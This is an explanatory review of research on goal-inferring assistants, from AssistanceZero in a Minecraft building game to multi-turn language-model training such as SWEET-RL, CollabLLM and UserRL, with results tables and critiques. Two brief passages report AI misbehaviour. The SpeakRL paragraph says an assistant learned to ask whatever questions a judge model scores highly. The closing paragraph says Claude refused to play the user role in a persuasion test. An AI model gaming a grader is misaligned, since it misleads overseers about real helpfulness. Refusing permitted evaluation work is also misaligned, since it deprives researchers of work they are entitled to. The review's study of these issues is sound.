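| Labels from the blueprint | Only for blocks that it places | For every cell at every step |
| Learns to predict the human's action | No | Yes |
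| Use of recorded play | Three passes over the latest batch | About four uses of each step, from the last 16 rounds |
| Memory | No | Yes |
| Steps of play | 4.9 million | 8.2 million |

AssistanceZero also used far more computation per step.

Replaying old data could be an advantage. PPO has to discard old play because its gradient estimate is valid only for a policy close to the one that collected the data. The goal predictor can keep training on old play, because the house a history came from is still the correct label sixteen rounds later, however much the assistant's policy has changed.

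The gap probably depends on both the goal labels and the search. The labels alone can't explain it, because PPO didn't improve when it got them, and the search can't compute rewards without a goal prediction. It's still unclear how much of the 27% requires a tree search and how much would come from any method that turned the predictions into actions.

A simple assistant without reinforcement learning or tree search could test this. Its goal output would be trained on episodes of the human model building alone. The assistant would then place the most probable missing block within reach if its probability is above 50%, and otherwise walk towards the nearest cell that meets this threshold. If it built 20% of the house, most of AssistanceZero's advantage would come from predicting what to build, whereas if it built only 5%, longer-term planning would matter more.

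Another test would give PPO the 11,000 probabilities as an extra input and replace its actual rewards with the expected rewards that the search uses. PPO would then receive +0.4 for a 70% block every time. A third test would run AssistanceZero with a search of only one step, as in the first row of Hamrick and colleagues' results. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report any of these experiments, so the evidence supports the whole combination better than it supports their explanation of why it works.

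### When a goal doesn't divide into cells

Predicting each cell separately works because MBAG's reward is a sum over cells. Many goals can't be split up this way. For example, a program that passes only if all its parts fit together gets no credit for individual plausible lines, and the marginal probability of each line can be very misleading.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) illustrates the problem using two people who predict a series of coin tosses. One thinks the coin lands heads two thirds of the time. The other thinks it always lands the same way, with a two in three chance that this is heads. Both give any single toss a one in three chance of tails. But the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of about one in 59,000, while the second still gives it one in three.

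Something similar would happen in a version of MBAG that gave a single point for a finished wall of ten blocks. Suppose the wall is either all stone or all wood, with equal probability. Each block is then equally likely to be stone or wood. An assistant that builds the whole wall in stone has a 50% chance of earning the point, while one that mixes the materials has no chance. But from the marginal probabilities alone, each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations seems to have a one in 1,024 chance. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) proves more generally that a predictor can get every marginal probability exactly right and still lead to decisions no better than random guesses.

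AssistanceZero partly remedies this because its network makes new predictions after every step. Once the human lays one stone, the network can switch its prediction to stone for every cell of the wall. The predictions can therefore reflect dependencies between cells by responding to the human's actions, including those simulated in the search. But this doesn't help when the assistant has to commit to several cells before the human has given any clue.

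### Guessing whole goals instead

A different approach is to keep a short list of complete goals. Each goal is internally consistent, so a wall is all stone in one candidate and all wood in another. However, finding good candidates among so many possibilities is difficult.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang et al., 2024) studies this in a guessing game. Someone stacks lettered blocks to spell an English word of three to eight letters, and an observer tries to guess the word before it is finished. Depending on the round, the blocks can spell between 145 and 807 words. Exact inference would give each word a probability and update it after every move by simulating how someone who wanted that word would act.

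Their method keeps only 2 to 50 guesses. After each move, it proposes new words that complete the letters already stacked, reweights every guess by how well it explains all the moves so far, and discards the unlikely ones. For example, if the stack reads "ink", "pink" is an obvious guess. But if the player next puts a "t" on top of the unused "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, because someone spelling it would probably not cover the letter they needed.

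This method was about as accurate as exact inference and used a fraction of the computation. The second step, reweighting the guesses, is essential when the proposals are poor. With a crude proposal method and 50 guesses, reweighting raised the average probability of the true word from 7% to 16%. The method also matched the guesses of 100 human participants more closely than exact inference did, and the version that matched them best kept only two guesses at a time.

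In more open-ended tasks, a language model can propose the candidate goals. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that lists possible goals in plain English, such as "vanilla cake for 12" and "no dairy", and revises the list as the conversation continues. The language model compares pairs of goal sets to judge which is more likely, and the assistant can ask the user about the doubtful ones. Ma and colleagues do not claim that this method finds the best action or that its estimates settle over time.

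For MBAG, 50 whole houses would be a crude substitute for the 11,000 probabilities. None of the 50 would be exactly right, and if they all had the same weight, the estimated probability of stone in a cell could only change in steps of 2%. But the list would represent relationships between cells that the per-cell prediction can't, such as a door that is in one of two places and never in both. Producing the list would require a model that can propose plausible complete houses, which is harder to learn than predicting the contents of one cell at a time.

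## Does the better assistant help real people?

AssistanceZero built 27% of the house for a simulated human, but it could misinterpret what real people do, since they may build in a different order, pause longer or make different mistakes. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared eight models of human behavior, chose one to train an assistant with, and tested that assistant with 16 people.

### Eight simulated humans

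Two of the models simply maximize reward. One is the PPO builder that worked from a visible blueprint, and the other is a similar builder trained with AlphaZero. Both assume that people nearly always choose the best action. The PPO builder's entropy bonus leaves some randomness, which makes it an approximation of *Boltzmann rationality*, a common model of human choice. If $Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$, a Boltzmann-rational person chooses it with probability

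$$\pi_H(a) \propto e^{Q(a)/\tau}$$

where a larger $\tau$ means more randomness. Such a person often makes small mistakes but rarely makes costly ones.

Three more models learn by behaviour cloning from the 18 recorded sessions. One learns only from the nine sessions in which people built alone, another only from the nine with an assistant, and the third from all 18. Four of the five people in the recordings had played Minecraft before. In the assisted sessions, the person and the assistant could see each other build but couldn't talk.

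The last three models use *piKL*, which Jacob and colleagues introduced in 2022. Each one starts from a cloned policy and improves it with tree search. The simulated human can see the blueprint, so the search doesn't have to infer the goal. It scores actions with AssistanceZero's formula, but uses the cloned policy $\pi_{\text{BC}}$ in place of the assistant's own. A constant $c$ multiplies the second part of the score, which favours actions that the policy makes more probable, so a larger $c$ keeps the search closer to what the recorded people did. Laidlaw and colleagues chose $c = 30$ for piKL, whereas AssistanceZero's search uses $c = 1$.

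To see what $c$ does, suppose the search has run $N$ simulations and the scores of all the actions have evened out at some level $\alpha$. Setting each score equal to $\alpha$ gives the share of simulations that tried action $a$:

$$\frac{N(a)}{N} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{BC}}(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

Here is an example with 100 simulations and invented values:

| Action | Cloned policy | $Q$ | Share at $c=1$ | Share at $c=10$ | Share at $c=30$ |
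|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 60% | 0.5 | 11% | 50% | 58% |
| Place a correct block | 30% | 1 | 88% | 44% | 34% |
| Place a wrong block | 10% | 0 | 1% | 6% | 8% |

With $c = 1$, the simulated human almost always places the correct block. With $c = 30$, it still waits about as often as the recorded people did but makes slightly fewer mistakes, and these small improvements add up over hundreds of steps.

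Laidlaw and colleagues' piKL models plan as if the other player will always wait. The simulated human therefore never plans to place a block just to show the assistant its goal. It may still do things that happen to be informative, because the people whose play was recorded did them.

### Predicting what people do

Laidlaw and colleagues measured how well each model predicts real players by its *cross entropy*, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the action the person took. A lower cross entropy means better predictions. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual in the software they used, a cross entropy of 1.89 means that the model typically gave the person's action a probability of $e^{-1.89}$, or about 15%.

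The table gives the cross entropy for people building alone and the share of the house that each model completed on its own. Its cloned and piKL models use all 18 sessions.

| Human model | Cross entropy | Typical probability of the person's action | % after 10 minutes | % after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 1 in 200,000 | 99 | 100 |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 1 in 940 | 100 | 100 |
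| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 1 in 7 | 41 | 71 |
| piKL | 1.98 | 1 in 7 | 75 | 91 |
| Real people | – | – | 80 | 95 |

The PPO builder predicts people's actions worse than a model that gives the same probability to each of the roughly 12,000 actions, which would have a cross entropy of about 9.4. The builder has learned one efficient way to build and gives almost no probability to anything else, so its cross entropy rises sharply when people build differently.

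The cloned model predicts individual actions best but builds too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that its errors compound, because a mistake can put it in a situation that nobody in the recordings faced, where another mistake is more likely. piKL predicts almost as well and builds at close to human speed.

But the researchers chose $c = 30$ because it predicted fairly well and closely matched human speed, so the match in speed is not independent evidence that the piKL model is realistic. With $c = 10$, the model completed 60% of the house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people, and its cross entropy rose to 2.28. With $c = 50$, the cross entropy fell to 1.91, but the model had completed only 65% of the house after ten minutes.

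### Which human model produces the best assistant?

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight, using 100 episodes per pair. The table shows how many times the human model had to place or break a block. The first column of numbers is the median over all eight models used in testing, and the second is for the piKL model trained on all the recordings.

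| Assistant trained with | Median human actions | Actions by the piKL model |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 241 | 250 |
| PPO | 227 | 230 |
| AlphaZero | 212 | 215 |
| Behaviour cloning (three models) | 190–204 | 204–208 |
| piKL (three models) | 176–182 | 183–192 |

The assistants trained with the two reward-maximizing builders helped least. Laidlaw and colleagues take this as evidence against modelling people as rational or Boltzmann-rational, but they don't test what goes wrong. The problem is probably, at least in part, that training with a near-perfect builder makes the assistant give too much weight to a single block. In the hut and hall example, the fourth block made the hall eight times as likely as the hut, because someone building a hut would lay it by mistake one time in ten. If the builder used in training made this mistake only one time in a thousand, the same block would make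 the hall 800 times as likely. When a real person lays the block by accident, the assistant then needs much more evidence to correct its estimate.

Training with such fast builders could also make the assistant too passive. The PPO builder finishes 79% of the house in three minutes, so it would soon place most of the blocks that the assistant could place. At $\gamma = 0.95$, placing a block five steps before the human would have is worth only 0.23 to the assistant, compared with 0.64 for placing one 20 steps before. An assistant that trains with a fast builder therefore has little reason to take risks that would be worthwhile with a slower one.

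The reward-maximizing builders also waste a lot of actions. Building alone, the PPO model placed or broke a block 389 times on average and the AlphaZero model 519 times, compared with 250 for piKL. The PPO and AlphaZero models may often place a block and break it again, since this barely lowers their reward. The AlphaZero builder also lost 0.2 points whenever it did nothing, which favored acting over waiting. An assistant trained with such a builder may learn to ignore actions that would be informative if a person took them. None of the eight assistants helped the PPO builder, which took between 401 and 537 actions with them, compared with 389 alone.

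The advantage of piKL over behaviour cloning is less certain. Three of the eight test partners are piKL models and three are cloned models, so assistants trained with either kind are tested with familiar kinds of partner more often than those trained with PPO or AlphaZero. Assistants trained with piKL did about as well as those trained with cloning when the partner was a cloned model, and better when it was a piKL model, whose building speed is closer to that of real people. For the remaining experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues used the assistant trained with the piKL model of all 18 sessions.

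### Assistants that only imitate

Developers often train language-model assistants by imitation first, so Laidlaw and colleagues built two assistants in a similar way. To make the *pretrained* assistant, they recorded the best cloned human model building houses in 10,000 episodes, removed the blueprints from the recordings, and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. The assistant takes the actions it predicts the human would take, much as a code-completion tool suggests the next line.

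The assistant chooses its actions at a *temperature* of 0.3, which means raising each probability to the power 1/0.3 and rescaling the results to add up to one. If the network gives three actions probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the assistant takes them 91%, 9% and 0.2% of the time. When the network is confident that the human will place a certain block, the assistant usually places it. When many different blocks seem possible, waiting or moving is usually the most likely single action.

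The second assistant adds *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the network learns to copy the experienced player who acted as the assistant in nine of the recorded sessions. The researchers tried 540 combinations of settings and kept the one whose assistant built the largest share of the house. They tested all the assistants with the piKL human model.

| Assistant | Overall goal % | Human actions | Assistant goal % |
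|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 ± 0.8 | 245 ± 4 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8 ± 0.7 | 240 ± 4 | 2.3 ± 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4 ± 0.7 | 241 ± 4 | 2.9 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6 ± 2.4 | 179 ± 11 | 26.0 ± 3.3 |

AssistanceZero reduced the human model's work by 27%, while fine-tuning reduced it by less than 2%. The saved work is the clear benefit, since the increase in the overall percentage of the goal completed is within the error bars.

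Predicting the human's next action is a poor way to help, because the human was about to take that action anyway. A good assistant would work on the roof while the human builds a wall. The pretraining recordings contain no examples of this, since the simulated builder worked alone. The expert's sessions do contain examples, but nine sessions with one expert are very little data for learning when to help and how to guess the goal. Copying the expert's actions also doesn't teach the assistant why the expert chose them.

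AssistanceZero, by contrast, practised for millions of steps and received the blueprint as a training label at each one. More expert recordings might have made fine-tuning work much better. But the researchers tuned the fine-tuned assistant more thoroughly than the PPO assistants, apparently on houses from the test set, which should have favoured it.

Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train an assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They give three reasons:

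- The usual method has one agent to train, and a second player in the game makes it hard to apply.
- Raters normally compare two versions of a single response. In MBAG that would mean comparing single actions, such as a step to the left and a step up, with no clear way to say which is more useful.
- Fine-tuning alone often comes close to the full method in language models.

The last reason is weak here because a fine-tuned assistant that builds 3% of the house has plenty of room to improve, so further training could help far more than it does for a capable language model. Raters could also compare whole minutes of play instead of single steps, although that would take much more of their time. AssistanceZero beat an assistant trained to imitate a small set of recordings, but it could still lose to one trained on people's ratings.

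### Sixteen people build a house

In the human study, each of the 16 participants received a different house from the test set and built it five times. The first time was for practice. After that, they built it once alone, once with the fine-tuned assistant, once with AssistanceZero and once with an experienced human player who, like the assistants, couldn't see the blueprint.

Someone who has built the same house four times will probably build it faster the fifth time. To keep practice from favouring one assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues varied the order with a Latin square, so that each condition came first, second, third and last equally often. They told participants nothing about the three assistants, not even whether they were different. After each house, participants rated the assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and answered questions such as whether it understood their intentions.

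| Assistant | Helpfulness, with 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Experienced human | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

AssistanceZero was clearly more helpful than the fine-tuned assistant, which participants described as no help at all. AssistanceZero's rating of 3.1 was about 60% of the way from the fine-tuned assistant's rating to the human expert's. It was close to the middle of the scale and almost a full point below the expert's. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge a "sizeable gap", which fits these ratings better than their statement elsewhere that AssistanceZero is "nearly as helpful" as the expert.

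The researchers also counted how many times each participant placed or broke a block, and divided that count by the same person's count when building alone. A participant who needed 250 actions alone and 200 with the assistant would score 0.8. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test for a reduction). The paper charts the reduction but doesn't state an average.

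Taking fewer actions doesn't necessarily save time. A participant might place fewer blocks but spend longer watching the assistant or walking around it. The ratings suggest that people found the assistant useful overall, but completion times would have helped show whether it made them faster.

### How the assistant responds to corrections

Participants were most impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. After they broke one or two of its wrong blocks, it often broke the others itself, as it did with the stone walls that were one block too high.

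During a game, the assistant's predicted blueprint changes because the history it receives as input changes. Its network stays the same, so the correction is lost when the next game starts, and the assistant has to infer that person's wishes again.

Laidlaw and colleagues also published a video in which a participant starts a roof and the assistant continues it, leaving the participant free to work on another part of the house. An assistant can't learn this kind of division of labour just by predicting the human's next block.

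The evidence for these behaviours is selected videos and participants' comments. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report how often the assistant generalized from a correction, or how often it removed blocks that the person wanted to keep. They could measure both by checking recordings of the study to see what the assistant did in the minute after a participant broke one of its blocks.

### What the study couldn't test

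Sixteen people are enough to detect a large difference in ratings, such as the one between AssistanceZero and the fine-tuned assistant. But they are too few to show whether the assistant works better for beginners than for experienced players, or for simple houses than for complicated ones. Each house also had only one builder, so an unusual result could come from the house or the person.

Participants always knew exactly what they wanted, because the game could display the blueprint. People designing their own house would change their minds, and might like something that the assistant built by mistake. An assistant trained on fixed blueprints has no experience with users whose goals change partway through. By the later rounds, participants had also practised building the same house several times, which probably made them easier to predict than people building something for the first time.

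The ban on talking makes the game a purer test of learning from actions, but it removes the easiest way to explain a goal. If the participant could say "the roof should be wood", even a weak assistant would avoid many mistakes. The human expert would presumably benefit too, so we can't tell whether talking would narrow or widen the gap between the expert and AssistanceZero.

The study did not include a PPO assistant, so the claim that AssistanceZero is better than PPO rests entirely on simulations. The best PPO assistant built only 7.2% of the house when working with a simulated human, so it would probably have helped real people very little, though nobody has tested this.

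For the same reason, we don't know how much the choice of human model mattered to the participants. They played only with the assistant trained with piKL. If they had also played with one trained with the PPO builder, the study could have tested whether a realistic human model matters as much with real people as it does in simulation.

### BlockAssist

In 2025, Gensyn released BlockAssist, a public demonstration that let anyone with a suitable computer play Minecraft with its assistant. The demonstration could have supplied data from far more players. In its announcement, Gensyn describes the same basic setup as AssistanceZero, including the tree search.

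The main change was that training continued after release. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their assistant in advance and kept it fixed during the human study. According to Gensyn's *BlockAssist (Paused)*, the program instead trained a model on the player's own machine after each session. The player then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Gensyn's test network recorded the contribution. The company wanted to demonstrate both a new kind of assistant and training spread across many people's computers.

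It is less clear what these models learned. Gensyn's *Using BlockAssist* shows a sample upload whose name begins with "blockassist-bc", and "BC" is the usual abbreviation for behaviour cloning. One model's files on Hugging Face, from October 2025, include a folder path containing "bc_human" and "human_with_assistant". These names suggest that a session trained a copy of the *player*, similar to the cloned human models, rather than repeating AssistanceZero's full training. Such copies could be valuable, because Laidlaw and colleagues had recordings of only five people. But someone would still have to train an assistant with them to make it more helpful.

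Neither the announcement nor the manual reports how much of a house the assistant built, whether it saved players any work, or whether it improved with more sessions. A press release from Gensyn (2025) reports more than 165,000 users and 2 million trained models, but these figures cover its whole test network, including other projects, and measure participation rather than helpfulness. Gensyn has since discontinued BlockAssist and keeps the documentation only for reference.

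## Do language-model assistants face the same difficulty?

Language-model assistants share three of the MBAG assistant's difficulties. The user's goal is hidden, because people who ask for a program or a travel plan usually leave out much of what they want. The conversation can take many turns, and often nobody knows whether it went well until the end. Credit assignment is therefore hard here too, since a program may pass its tests after the tenth message because of a question asked in the second.

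The main difference is that a language model starts with a strong prior about what people want, because it has already been trained to predict an enormous amount of human writing, whereas the MBAG assistant started with random weights and guessed blindly. The toy model of the assistant that learned to copy the human's last block shows how much this can matter. In each row below, the assistant starts by placing a block half the time.

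| First guesses that are right | Lowest probability of placing a block during training |
|---|---|
| 1 in 40 | about one in 40 million |
| 1 in 5 | 34% |
| 2 in 5 | 49% |

An assistant whose guesses are right one time in five at the start of training is barely affected by this difficulty. A pretrained model is therefore unlikely to learn to do nothing for the reason the MBAG assistant did. But it can learn other unhelpful habits, such as answering immediately when it should have asked a question.

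### A hidden program or web page

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called *ColBench* to study this kind of conversation. In its programming task, the assistant must write a Python function of up to 50 lines, given only a short description and the function's name and inputs. A second language model plays the user. It can see a reference program and answers questions in ordinary language, but it doesn't write code. The assistant has ten rounds to ask questions and submit a solution. Ten hidden tests then check the program, and the reward is either 1 or 0.

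In the other task, the assistant writes a web page of around 100 lines of HTML. In each round, the simulated user compares the assistant's page with a hidden reference page and describes the differences. The final reward is between 0 and 1 and depends on the visual similarity of the two pages, as measured by an image-recognition network. Each task has about 10,000 training examples.

These conversations are easier than MBAG in some ways. The assistant can ask the user what the goal is, and no partner earns points of its own. A failed program also scores no worse than submitting nothing, so the assistant can't gain by giving up.

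Asking questions helps a lot. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, had to reply at once, 6.9% of its programs passed all ten tests. With up to ten rounds of conversation, 22.4% did. OpenAI's GPT-4o improved from 16.2% to 40.4%. Neither model had any training on ColBench, so they already knew how to ask useful questions. (Both date from 2024, and their scores are no guide to what current assistants can do.)

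### A critic that can see the answer

Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on recorded conversations, 15,000 about programs and 6,000 about web pages. The simplest of their three methods, *rejection fine-tuning*, trains the model to imitate the successful conversations. The second, a multi-turn version of *direct preference optimization* (DPO), takes two conversations about the same task and makes the replies in the better one more likely and those in the worse one less likely. DPO also reinforces a pointless question if the conversation happened to end well.

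The third method, SWEET-RL, first trains a *privileged critic*, which scores each reply and can see the reference program or page. The assistant never sees it. Write $\theta$ for the reference and $A(h_t, a_t, \theta)$ for the critic's score for reply $a_t$ after history $h_t$. For a better conversation (+) and a worse one (−), the critic's training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\sum_t A(h_t^+, a_t^+, \theta) - \beta\sum_t A(h_t^-, a_t^-, \theta)\right)$$

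where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\beta$ is a constant. If $\beta = 1$ and the scores add up to 1.5 in the better conversation and 0.5 in the worse one, the critic gives the right ranking a probability of $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. Training pushes this probability up.

This formula uses only the totals, so a single pair of conversations can't show which reply made the difference. The critic has to learn that from many tasks. For example, questions about a special case that appears in the reference program should be more common in successful conversations, and a critic that can read the program can recognize such a question immediately.

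In the second stage, the assistant writes 16 possible replies at each point in a recorded conversation. The critic ranks them, and DPO trains the assistant to prefer replies from the top half to those from the bottom half. This stage needs no further conversations with a user.

| Assistant | Average share of tests passed (%) | Programs that pass all tests (%) | Web page similarity (%) | Web pages closer to the reference than GPT-4o's (%) |
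|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 34.2 | 22.4 | 72.4 | 33.8 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 40.9 | 28.2 | 75.2 | 38.6 |
| Multi-turn DPO | 48.0 | 34.4 | 76.9 | 42.8 |
| SWEET-RL | 56.8 | 40.4 | 77.7 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 48.0 | 35.0 | 73.7 | 39.8 |
| o1-mini, untrained | 43.2 | 30.3 | 77.5 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 54.6 | 40.4 | 78.1 | 50.0 |

When Zhou and colleagues hid the reference program from the critic, so that it had to infer the goal, the success rate fell from 40.4% to 31.2%. This was lower than the success rate with multi-turn DPO, which has no critic.

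The success rate also depended on how the critic scored replies. Its score is the average, over the words of a reply, of how much more probable each word has become than it was in the original language model. The critic can therefore use the model's existing ability to predict text. When a new numerical output replaced these probabilities, the success rate was 36.2%. Without averaging over length, replies became shorter and shorter, and the success rate dropped to 3.6%.

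A critic with access to the answer may also reward lucky guesses. Suppose the user is equally likely to want missing values skipped or counted as zero. The critic would probably rank the correct guess first, a question about missing values second and the wrong guess last. The question then ranks above the guess "skip them" in only half of the tasks. Because only the ranking counts, the assistant has no clear reason to ask, even if asking gives better results on average. With ten equally likely options, the question ranks above any particular guess nine times out of ten. The method should teach an assistant to ask when a guess is unlikely to be right, but it may be less effective when there are only a few options. Zhou and colleagues don't report testing this.

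The SWEET-RL paper also doesn't test PPO, which learns from conversations that the current policy has just produced. Conversations with real people are expensive, so the paper uses a method that can learn from old recordings. Its results support the idea that late rewards make it hard to judge individual replies, and that access to the hidden goal during training helps, but they don't show that PPO would fail on ColBench. In the most relevant test, different critics had to pick the best of several replies. A standard value function, even one that could see the reference program, picked worse replies than SWEET-RL's critic. PPO relies on a value function, so it might have similar trouble.

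### PPO with simulated futures

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) showed that PPO can improve a language-model assistant. The assistant was Llama-3.1-8B, and GPT-4o-mini played a user who wanted help with a document, a program or a math problem.

To score a reply, they continued the conversation from that point with the simulated user and judged the result. If $m_j$ is the reply in turn $j$, its reward is

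$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}\left[R^*(\text{conversation so far},\ m_j,\ \text{simulated future})\right]$$

$R^*$ has three parts: success at the task, a penalty for making the user read and write a lot, and another language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. A question can earn a high reward even though it solves nothing by itself, because the simulated future includes the better answer it makes possible. These simulations resemble the ones that difference rewards would require in MBAG, but simulating two turns was enough here, instead of about 60 steps.

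The program computes task success by comparing the result with a reference solution, so this reward also depends on information that the assistant can't see.

| Assistant | Document similarity (BLEU) | Programs that pass (%) | Correct maths answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Original model, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 |
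| Fine-tuning, then PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

PPO achieved the best scores on documents and programs. In mathematics, it scored slightly lower than the fine-tuned model it started from, though the difference might be a single problem. Training showed no sign of the collapse seen in MBAG, but PPO had the help of a pretrained model, fine-tuning on good conversations, and a reward for each reply that took the next few turns into account. Wu and colleagues don't report a PPO run without the pretraining and fine-tuning. On the document task, rewards based only on the current reply worked less well than rewards that took later turns into account.

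The training also taught the model to ask more questions, but only partly taught it when to ask them. Wu and colleagues took the version trained with online DPO on programming and tested it on a different task, which mixes ambiguous and clear questions about a text. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model and 15% for GPT-4o. But it also did so on about 28% of the clear questions, compared with about 10% for the original model.

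In one study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants. Those with the trained assistant were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those with the original model. One participant complained that it asked for information they had already given.

### Rewarding the questions that lead to an answer

Many recent projects use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a version of PPO without a value network. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. If attempt $i$ earns $r_i$, its advantage is

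$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and std its standard deviation. If all attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that task. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group contains both successes and failures as

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

where $p$ is the chance of success and $G$ the number of attempts. With eight attempts and ColBench's starting success rate of 22.4%, this is 87%. With a success rate of 1%, it is only 8%. The problem is common in practice. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) measured it while training a small language model on short programming exercises, and 74% of the groups gave no signal. Learning then stalls, but a group that fails completely doesn't push the model towards doing nothing.

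In longer conversations, GRPO can discourage questions much as PPO discouraged placing blocks. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3 models in environments where a simulated user gives feedback at every turn. In one environment, used only for testing, the assistant asks questions to guess what the user is thinking of. Suppose it asks two questions and then guesses correctly, so its rewards are 0, 0 and 1. If half of the conversations in the group succeed, the total rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5.

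| Turn | Reward | Advantage from the turn's own reward | Advantage from the conversation's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Second question | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Correct guess | 1 | +1 | +1 |

When each turn is credited only with its own reward, every question gets −1, whether or not the conversation succeeds. The assistant learns to stop asking questions, even though it needs them to guess correctly. Qian and colleagues write that question turns get zero advantage, but by their formula the advantage is negative whenever the group's average score is above zero. They report that training quickly collapsed with this kind of reward.

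The remedy was to give every turn in a conversation the same value, as ordinary GRPO does, and to score the whole conversation so that earlier successes counted for more. With these rewards, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.565 across all eight environments, compared with 0.508 when the timing of successes didn't affect the reward. More elaborate ways of dividing the credit among turns didn't improve the average.

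Before reinforcement learning, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned each model on conversations in which GPT-4o played both the assistant and the user. Models without this step stopped improving early. With it, the 4-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 0.293 to 0.527, ahead of GPT-4o at 0.445. The gains were uneven. In a travel-booking environment, where the assistant has to find out the user's preferences, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.51. In an environment where the assistant only has to clarify vague requests, it rose from 1.74 to 1.81, and an untrained model eight times as large scored 1.83. The researchers had kept that environment out of training, so the small gain suggests that skill at asking good questions carried over only slightly.

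### Questions that ignore the answers

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) reports the closest parallel to PPO's failure in MBAG. The paper used GRPO to train an assistant that asks new users about their preferences and receives a reward only at the end. The assistant learned to ask questions, but it settled on fixed sequences and ignored the answers. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, it never adapted its questions to the user.

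GRPO reached 55–76% of the score of an "oracle", which presumably knows the user's preferences from the start. A different method, which reached 77–87%, used detailed preference data to train a separate model of what users want, then used that model to choose each question. As in AssistanceZero, one part learns to predict the goal directly, and another uses the prediction to choose what to do.

*Cold-Start Personalization* attributes GRPO's lower scores to credit assignment, but notes that the comparison changes two things at once, since GRPO had both a less informative training signal and a different way of choosing questions. The paper suggests a cleaner experiment that keeps the model of users' preferences fixed and trains only the choice of questions, with a reward at every step.

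Other projects reward the questions themselves. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model that asks for missing context in questions about images. It rewards questions that are relevant, new and address the ambiguity. Removing any one of these rewards made the questions substantially less effective, and removing the novelty reward caused the largest drop. Without it, the model tended to ask generic or repeated questions.

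In *SpeakRL* (2025), a language model judges each clarifying question, and the assistant's reward from this judge rose and levelled off early in training. The assistant therefore learned to ask questions the judge scores highly, which may not be the ones that help users most. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes another GRPO method that turns precise requests into vague ones and combines rewards for productivity, proactivity and personalization. According to the survey, the resulting agent asks questions only when necessary.

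*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) comes closest to the assistance POMDP. The hidden state is what the user really means, and at each turn the agent can think, ask or answer. GRPO trains it with a reward at every turn for how much information it gains. One simple version of such a reward would be

$$\log_2 p(\theta \mid h_{t+1}) - \log_2 p(\theta \mid h_t)$$

where $p(\theta \mid h)$ is the probability that a goal predictor gives to the user's true goal. If one question raises this probability from 1/4 to 1/2 and another raises it to 1, each earns 1 bit. A single question that goes straight from 1/4 to 1 earns 2 bits, so the assistant can't collect extra reward by splitting a good question into several small ones. But it would still gain by asking about details that make no difference to its answer, unless each question also had a cost.

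### An assistance game for chat

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to train language models with an assistance game. The user and the assistant take turns, and each message is an action. The state is the conversation so far. The hidden goal is a task description drawn from a large collection, and a language model plays a user who wants that task done. At the end, another language model uses the description to judge whether the assistant has completed the task. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests.

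As in any assistance game, the assistant should have more reason to ask questions and less reason to deceive than one trained on human ratings. If some tests are hidden even from the user, the assistant would gain by looking for bugs that the user would never notice.

Parts of this already exist. ColBench has a hidden program, a simulated user and hidden tests, and *CollabLLM* used PPO to train a model on a similar game. Neither includes AssistanceZero's explicit goal prediction. Predicting goals would be harder for language than for MBAG, because a written task doesn't divide neatly into cells with ten possible contents. Gensyn's CodeAssist divides the work differently, with one part choosing when to help and another writing the code.

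The main objection, that the assistant learns to help the *simulated* user and may misread real people, also applies to MBAG. With language models, the choice of simulator can change the results dramatically. *MIMESIS* (2026) took an agent trained with UserRL and tested it with several recent models playing the user. In the persuasion environment, the agent scored 45.2 with GPT-5.6 as the user and 8.7 with Kimi K3. It scored zero with Claude Opus 5, but only because Claude refused to play the role.

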